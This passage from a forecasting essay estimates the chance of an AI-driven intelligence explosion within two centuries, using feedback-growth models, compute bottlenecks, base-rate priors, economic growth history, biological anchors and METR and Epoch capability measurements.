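The simple equation treats progress as smooth and gives a single date for an explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead models progress as separate ideas that arrive at random, at a rate proportional to *A*^ε. Each idea multiplies *A* by some factor above 1, independently of the others. The threshold in this model is still *r* = 1, with an explosion certain above it and impossible otherwise, but the date is random.

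Luck matters more when each idea is larger. With Chan and colleagues' central values and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, the smooth equation blows up after 17 months. If each idea improves *A* by 1%, 90% of the blow-up dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles *A*, the range is 10 to 32 months, and if each multiplies it by ten, 7 to 57 months. Li and colleagues present these as illustrations, not forecasts, and there is no agreed way to measure the size of an idea.

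Large ideas would also make an explosion hard to notice in time. Suppose an observer knows the starting rate and the strength of the feedback, which is much more than real observers know, and has to tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each idea raises *A* by 1%, the observer can decide after about seven months, with an average of ten months left before the explosion. If each idea doubles *A*, the decision takes 17 months and leaves less than two.

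Uncertainty about *r* affects the late dates more than luck does. Since the blow-up takes 1/(ε*g*) years, the wait is long only if ε is close to zero. At *g* = 0.5, a wait of more than 100 years requires an ε between 0 and 0.02, and a wait of more than 200 years requires one between 0 and 0.01. The second range is half as wide, so it is half as likely if probability is spread evenly near zero. The chance of still waiting after *t* years therefore falls only as 1/*t*. If the chance of waiting more than a century is 10%, the chance of waiting more than two is 5%, compared with 1% under a constant yearly hazard.

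This tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite, even among cases where the explosion is certain to come. In one example, Li and colleagues use a distribution for *r* that matches the interval from 0.727 to 2.094. The probability that *r* exceeds 1 is 74%. Given that it does, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7% more than ten. By their formula, about 0.4% take more than two centuries. In this example, then, late dates barely reduce *p*, whereas the 26% chance that *r* is 1 or less reduces it by about a quarter. These waits are measured from the point when AI has taken over the research, and they assume that *r* stays constant afterwards. Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to push it below 1 eventually.

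In Li and colleagues' model, developers could also prevent the blow-up by moving part of the AI workforce from capabilities to safety research, but only if the share they move keeps growing. A fixed share only delays it. To get ordinary exponential growth instead at the central values, developers would have to divert 47% of the workforce when *A* is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times that level.

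### The length of each round

The equations above assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers must first train, test and deploy the new system. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether *A* can reach infinity.

If every generation takes at least a month, at most 120 fit into ten years, and *A* stays finite as long as each adds a finite amount. *A* can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time, so they must get shorter quickly enough. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total, but generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on take forever, because they shorten too slowly. If the generations do shorten quickly enough, even small gains make *A* infinite, provided that their sum is infinite.

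Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed never becomes infinite, but it still grows very rapidly. Computers are 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then rises sixteenfold every year, so they are more than 8,000 times as fast after six years.

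Li and colleagues find the same thing when they add a fixed delay to their own equation. With a three-month delay and the central values, *A* never becomes infinite, but its logarithm doubles about every six months. A tenfold total rise in *A* by some date would become about a hundredfold rise six months later and a ten-thousandfold rise after a year. Ord considers such growth, faster than exponential but always finite, the normal case once a model includes the generation time. Once generations can get no shorter, he expects steady growth at a machine-driven pace and then a plateau.

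### What the level of technology measures

In most of these models *A* stands for efficiency, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. The quantity that explodes is therefore the amount of AI labour. Ord regards this as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But a vast supply of labour at today's level of intelligence isn't superintelligence, and nobody has shown that such a supply would necessarily produce it. Much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not bring the same gains in work that nobody can score reliably.

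Some measures can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system goes from one mistake a day to one a month to none, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, although its success rate has only risen from high to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a popular measure of the length of task an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like this.

Cunningham and colleagues model the same concern by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop of AI improving AI needs only the narrow capabilities, so progress could accelerate in coding, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms while staying ordinary elsewhere.

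The loop might also speed up only part of AI development and then stall, because the parts that AI cannot improve would hold back the rest. In the data, such a growth spurt would look like the start of an explosion, but it would add little to *p*.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If experiments and research labour are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, automating the labour may not speed up AI progress much.

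A simple formula shows how severely a fixed number of experiments could limit research. Let research effort be 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*), where *L* is labour and *E* is the number of experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If AI multiplies labour by a thousand and the number of experiments stays the same, effort only rises from 1 to 1.998. If labour could replace experiments more easily, so that effort were the square root of *L* × *E*, the same increase in labour would raise effort about 32-fold.

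Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this objection in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software alone, without more or better chips. They agree that bottlenecks will slow progress, but they find plausible ways around them. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips can run more of them as software improves. In the formula above, if experiments also need only a tenth of the compute, effort rises about 20-fold. If they need only a thousandth, effort rises a thousandfold and the bottleneck is gone.

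The reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If ideas must be tested on models nearly as large as the largest, and those models keep growing, the savings in compute disappear. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of the two, but their results were inconclusive. A company could settle much of the dispute by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, but Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive.

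The supply of chips may also limit how much better algorithms help. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising quality further, even to a million, adds nothing unless compute also grows. This pattern may not continue, because past researchers had ever more compute and so had good reason to look for algorithms that exploit it. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for algorithms that don't need more compute, and find them.

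*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that friction slows progress more generally. As a company adds computing power and AI agents to a problem, more of their work gets lost or repeated, so the essay predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. This is an argument for a small *s*, based on judgement rather than measurement.

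None of these bottlenecks is permanent. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so research effort can still grow that fast even if the supply of chips limits it.

### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. For it to happen, the following product has to exceed 1:

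returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests of AI systems. Past data suggest that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. With *r* equal to 1, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points also triple research effort, which is roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

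The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

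Using a different published estimate of efficiency growth changes *r* and can reverse this result, even if the model is correct. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, as one listed estimate has it, and research effort still triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. If the engineers' true gain was twofold, the 9% becomes 4%, which falls short for either value of *r*.

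A different calculation points towards a weaker loop. Older estimates imply that raising a model's index score by one point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. Research benefits only to the extent that it relies on AI labour, which can be measured by AI labour's share of the research budget if companies divide their spending efficiently. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of the budget at the higher estimate and practically all of it at the lower one. Companies don't publish this share, but it could change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

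Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation seems to be moderate evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but weak evidence about the late 2020s and even weaker evidence about the next century.

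### Feedback through the whole economy

A company that sells better AI earns more money, buys more chips and uses them to train better AI. This loop can operate even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

Each extra loop makes acceleration easier, because the strengths add up. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, acceleration requires the software loop, the loop through training compute and data, and the loop through research compute to have a combined strength above 1. Loops with hypothetical strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would not be self-sustaining individually, but they would be together, with a total of 1.1. The economic loops are slow because building factories and power stations takes years.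 People can also block construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The economic literature on this question starts with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derives conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. The main obstacle in their analysis is the tasks that machines cannot do. For example, a household might spend half its income on machine-made goods and half on services that only people can provide, and always want the two in the same proportion. If the machine-made goods became free, the household could buy only twice as much of everything. Growth then depends on the essential things that are hardest to improve. It can explode only if machines take over almost every task, or if people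 are content to replace what machines do badly with what machines do well.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs of two routes to a singularity. Consumers might shift their spending towards information goods as these become cheaper, until the fastest-growing part of the economy makes up most of it. Or businesses might replace workers with computers and other capital, which should raise capital's share of income and speed up productivity growth. Some of his indicators moved in the direction these routes imply, but he concluded that, taken together, his tests suggested the singularity was not near.

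His data predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how current systems are affecting the economy, but newer evidence looks much the same. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. This is evidence against an economy-wide explosion already under way. It is poor evidence about a software explosion, which could run for some time inside a few companies before it appeared in national statistics.

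In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. At 3% a year an economy doubles in 23 years, and at 30% in less than three. The main reason to expect such growth is that an economy can use its output to build more AI workers, whereas it cannot produce more human workers simply by investing more. The added AI workers would produce more ideas and more output, which could be used to build still more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but did not think high confidence was justified.

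An economic explosion could happen without a singularity, or a singularity without an economic explosion. Millions of machines no more intelligent than people might make output double every few years, and a superintelligence might exist for a while before the economy changed much. Economic models are therefore relevant to *p* mainly because growth would supply money and chips for AI research.

### From conditions to probabilities

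These models replace a vague dispute with specific conditions for an explosion. In them, full automation of AI research is not enough. *r* must also stay above 1 for long enough, and chips or slow generations can interrupt the process. But the models cannot show that these conditions hold, and their equations may have the wrong form. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A* instead of a power of it, for example, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

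More data will be of limited help. Ord points out that whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time depends on its whole course, so measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule this out unless we already know the form of the equation. Even then, the differences between curves can be tiny. At *g* = 0.5, the first doubling takes only three and a half days less with ε = 0.02 than with ε = 0, yet the curve with ε = 0.02 reaches infinity in a century and the other never does. No current measure of AI progress is nearly precise enough to detect such a difference.

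## What base rates and biological comparisons imply for two centuries

A forecaster can also leave the mechanism aside and use a base rate, which is how often comparable things have happened in the past. AGI has no base rate of its own because nobody has built it yet, but seventy years of failed attempts are evidence about how hard it is to build.

### Seventy failed attempts

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates the probability of AGI from the failure to build it so far. By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He treats each year since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched the field of AI research, as one attempt to build it. He assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with an estimate of that chance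 and lowers it after each failure.

The best-known way to do this is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace initially treated every value of the unknown chance as equally likely. This works like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. The first attempt then has a 1/2 chance of success, and after 70 failures the next one has a 1/72 chance.

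Davidson's version usually keeps the single imaginary success but lets the number of imaginary failures, β, vary. The first-year chance is 1/(β + 1), so β = 1/(first-year chance) − 1. After 70 real failures, the chance of failing again next year is (β + 70)/(β + 71), the year after that it is (β + 71)/(β + 72), and so on. When we multiply 200 of these fractions, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

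P(AGI within 200 years) = 1 − (β + 70)/(β + 270).

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 74% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 63% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 54% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 35% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 16% |
| 1/3000 | 0.03% | 6% |

The probability of AGI by 2226 is above one half if the first-year chance is higher than 1/131. Two people can therefore agree on everything that has happened since 1956 and still disagree about whether AGI is more likely than not by then, only because one starts from 1/100 and the other from 1/300. Seventy years without AGI do little to resolve this disagreement. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries is not surprised that it hasn't arrived, so the estimate of 1/300 falls only to 1/370.

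Laplace's 74% is the least credible figure in the table. It requires even odds in 1956 that AGI would arrive within a year, and 91% odds that it would arrive within ten. It is also very sensitive to any initial doubt that AGI is possible. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of seventy straight failures if AGI is possible is only 1 in 71. If we had initially put a 10% chance on AGI being impossible, those failures would raise that chance to 89% and cut the two-century figure from 74% to 8%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the 10% would rise only to 12%, and the two-century figure would fall from 35% to 31%.

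To better estimate the first-year chance, Davidson compared AGI with other goals. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. Eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures, so he derived both a conservative 1/300 and an optimistic 1/50. He also assumed that two past developments had transformed work and society. AGI can't be more likely than transformative developments in general, which gave him a ceiling of 1/130. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all these arguments "fairly weak". Over two centuries, that range gives a 16% to 54% chance of AGI, and the ceiling of 1/130 gives almost exactly 50%.

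The forecaster also has to decide how firmly to hold the initial estimate. If the imaginary success counts as half a success, which Davidson considers reasonable too, each real failure lowers the estimate more. The two-century figure drops from 54% to 39% for a first-year chance of 1/100, and from 35% to 28% for 1/300. This choice barely changes his forecasts for 2036, but it matters more over longer periods.

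A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, called it useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The complaint is partly fair, since nobody in 1956 had a 1/300 chance of building AGI by the following year. Davidson tested versions in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The annual chance then starts near zero and rises, and after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. That is close enough for a forecast to 2036, but doubling the annual chance throughout two centuries would raise the total probability from 35% to 58%.

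All these figures are for AGI, and they hold only if people keep trying for the whole period. To get *p*, we multiply them by the chance that an explosion follows before 2226. If that chance were one half, 54% would become 27% and 35% would become about 18%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt. He set the chance per attempt so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same forecast as before. AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, so each year counted as about two and a half typical ones. This raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system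 instead raised it to 15%. His overall estimate, which combined all three measures and a small chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

The effect over two centuries is less clear. With a first-year chance of 1/300, research effort that grew by 11% a year until 2226 would raise the probability of AGI from 35% to 51%. But effort would then have to increase about a billionfold, and there aren't enough people for that. If it instead grows by 11% a year for forty years and the number of researchers then stays constant, the probability is only about 26%, because each further 1% of accumulated work takes longer than the last. A measure that doubles the chance for 2036 can therefore reduce the chance for 2226. AI systems could keep research effort growing after the number of human researchers stops rising, but if they can replace those researchers, most of what the forecast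 is meant to predict has already happened.

Computing power has the same problem in a more extreme form. By Davidson's figures, the computing power behind the largest AI system grew by nearly eighteen orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. Two more centuries at that pace would add over fifty more. The growth has to stop somewhere, and the number of attempts left depends on where it stops, which we cannot work out from a count of past failures.

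### Growth that speeds up

Past changes in the growth rate of the world economy provide another reference class. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) described two million years of estimated world output as three modes of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each new mode was about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He thought this "weakly suggests" that another mode might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had suggested a transition within about fifty years and a doubling time between one month and four years. Both estimates rely on only two past transitions, so it isn't surprising that they differ so much.

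The estimate also depends on whether we measure the time between transitions in years or in economic growth. Two transitions in roughly 10,000 years give a 4% chance of one in any 200 years. But if a growth mode ends once output has grown a few hundredfold, we should expect another transition by 2226, because two centuries of growth at 3% a year would multiply output about 370 times.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) replaces the separate modes with a single equation. It has the same form as the simple feedback equation for AI progress, with world output in place of AI technology and random shocks added. In Roodman's preferred estimate, based on output since 10,000 BCE, the feedback exponent is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. The feedback arises because a larger economy produces more ideas,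 and everyone can use the same idea at the same time.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits an equation to the history of world output and gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. It puts the probability that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This assumes the equation is correct, which Roodman's own tests count against. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 1527. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast. When he included in the model natural resources that growth uses up, the boom turned into a collapse.

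The main objection is that growth stopped accelerating long ago. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and world population growth has halved since its peak in 1968. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so its growth rate falls over time. An economy that starts at 100 reaches 500 after two centuries if it adds 2 a year, and more than 5,000 if it grows by 2% a year.

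Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* similarly argues that models of this kind are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880. AI workers could restore the loop, because an economy with more output can build more of them. This answers the objection well, but it makes the growth record less useful as independent evidence, because whether growth explodes now depends on whether AI can replace researchers, which is what we wanted the record to help us estimate.

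*How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against using the model to predict transformative AI. It says the model is mainly useful for countering the claim that such AI would be unprecedented or deserves a low prior probability. This seems right, and it somewhat weakens Thorstad's case for treating a singularity as an extraordinary claim. The pace of history has changed by large factors before, though never because machines were improving machines.

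### Biological anchors

Another approach starts from biology, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI. The low end of her range is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which comes to roughly 10²⁴ operations over thirty years at about 10¹⁵ a second. The high end is the computation performed by every animal nervous system throughout evolution, which she put at 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra spread her probability over several such anchors, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend to estimate when they could afford each amount.

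She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. According to Open Philanthropy, she put the probability of its arrival at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

The anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, but falling computing prices could close much of that gap within two centuries. Davidson used a tentative projection from Cotra's draft in which the price of computing falls a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. If it kept falling at that rate, by about 2160 a training run on the scale of evolution would cost about $4.6 million, as much as training the large language model GPT-3 did in 2020. But physical limits on chips might end the trend long before then. The method therefore supports a high two-century probability only for someone who expects computing to keep getting cheaper, or who thinks that AI needs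 far less computation than evolution did.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. By then, developers had trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and none was an AGI. This is only moderate evidence against the lowest anchor, because even the version Davidson used gave AGI just a 50% chance by that point. The world economy still grows by about 3% a year. The anchors were most useful when AI systems could do so little that a brain was the best available guide to what more computation might bring, but forecasters can now measure the systems themselves.

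### Whether the past has a shape

Anyone who extends a growth curve or a price trend assumes that the future will continue the past. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over AI's future is largely about this assumption. To justify believing that AGI is near, they write, people have to show that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. The data can't establish the last two, because anyone who fits a curve has to choose its form first. Kurzweil took much of his data from Theodore Modis, a critic of the singularity, and saw exponential growth where Modis saw the middle of an S-curve that would flatten out.

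The record of such extrapolations is poor. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The 1960 formula that predicted infinite population in November 2026 fit the data much better. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says that it matches the data from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century extraordinarily well. Yet population growth peaked only eight years after the formula was published. The economist Javier Birchenall argues that its lead author, Heinz von Foerster, had turned temporary demographic changes into timeless laws.

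Sceptics who extrapolate have the same difficulty. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but use in the United States is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini object that an S-curve model applied to history on a grand scale "assumes what it tries to explain".

Their criticism is a good reason to distrust a date like 2047, but a weaker reason to distrust a two-century estimate. AGI could arrive by 2226 through slow and irregular progress, without any exponential trend. And if we don't know what long-run trend history follows, we have no more reason to be confident that AGI won't arrive than that it will. Davidson's method doesn't depend on such a trend when it counts calendar years, but it does assume that AI research resembles earlier ambitious projects. He suggested testing the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter,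 but left this for future research.

### A starting point

Davidson described his question as one for somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used and whether AGI existed yet. This person wouldn't know whether the AI systems of 2026 can recognise a cat or write software. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this kind of information made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Someone who thinks today's systems are close to AGI has reason to raise those probabilities instead.

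The adjustment can easily matter more than the choice of prior. Suppose what we know about current systems is five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2226 as if it won't. Then a starting probability of 16% rises to 48%, 35% to 73%, and 54% to 86%.

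## Measurements of how fast AI is improving and how much AI contributes

Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know what AI systems can do, but researchers who test the systems can measure how fast they improve. In 2026, METR and several AI companies also tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from AI itself. These figures are evidence about how soon human-level AI might arrive and whether the feedback loop has started.

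### The length of a task

METR's time horizon rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. With *b* = 1 and a horizon of four hours, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These are hours of human work, so the system may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. It may also still fail at much of what an employee does in an afternoon.

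| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on a new set of tasks |

The values up to GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a March correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In the January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Most later estimates are near four months, or about eightfold growth a year. METR also found roughly the seven-month pace in nine other benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving, so the growth isn't limited to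 software.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they can't keep up those increases once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of their computing budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

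### The Epoch index

No single test can track AI for long, because systems soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the capabilities and difficulties together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who never met. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

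In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before then.

Epoch AI fitted several curves to AI models' scores over time. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as steep. People invented reasoning models when AI did little of the research, so an acceleration in scores alone doesn't show that AI has begun to improve AI.

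The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success went with a gain of about five points on Epoch's index. A gain of fifteen points a year then corresponds to three doublings, or one every four months. Time horizons are thus the kind of exponentially growing measure Thorstad asked for, and they are closer to research ability than chess ratings are. But the same progress is a straight line on Epoch's index, so the exponential curve alone is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

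### Running out of long tasks

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Suppose a suite contains ten tasks of 16 hours each and *b* is 1. A system that solves eight of them has a horizon of 64 hours, and one that solves nine has a horizon of 144 hours, so a single lucky success more than doubles the result. Adding longer tasks helps, but METR would have to pay specialists for weeks of work to time each one properly.

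Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, on 20 November. Its full title includes a warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure. They added far longer tasks to the test suite, and METR estimated how long people would need to complete them. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks of about a work week on this suite, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

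The update also included work that computers cannot grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system that runs AI research would have to choose research directions well, which is another task that computers cannot grade.

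### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores of unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, staffing and algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about fifteen employees.

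METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 without the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

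Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some staff on the project disagreed with one another about how to interpret the evidence.

METR first looked at training compute as a possible cause. Anthropic uses more and more of it, but METR is confident that its growth did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

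METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would hold back progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. If returns to research were diminishing steeply, signs of that should have begun to show. But a singularity would require progress to continue through many generations of AI, and twelve months is short by comparison.

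The study also has serious limits, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for how long the acceleration might last. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show rivals how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

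The result covers one company and tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate gains in messier work. People also still run the research. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. METR measured a faster version of human research, a much earlier stage of recursive self-improvement than the one Good described.

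### Whether the acceleration is real

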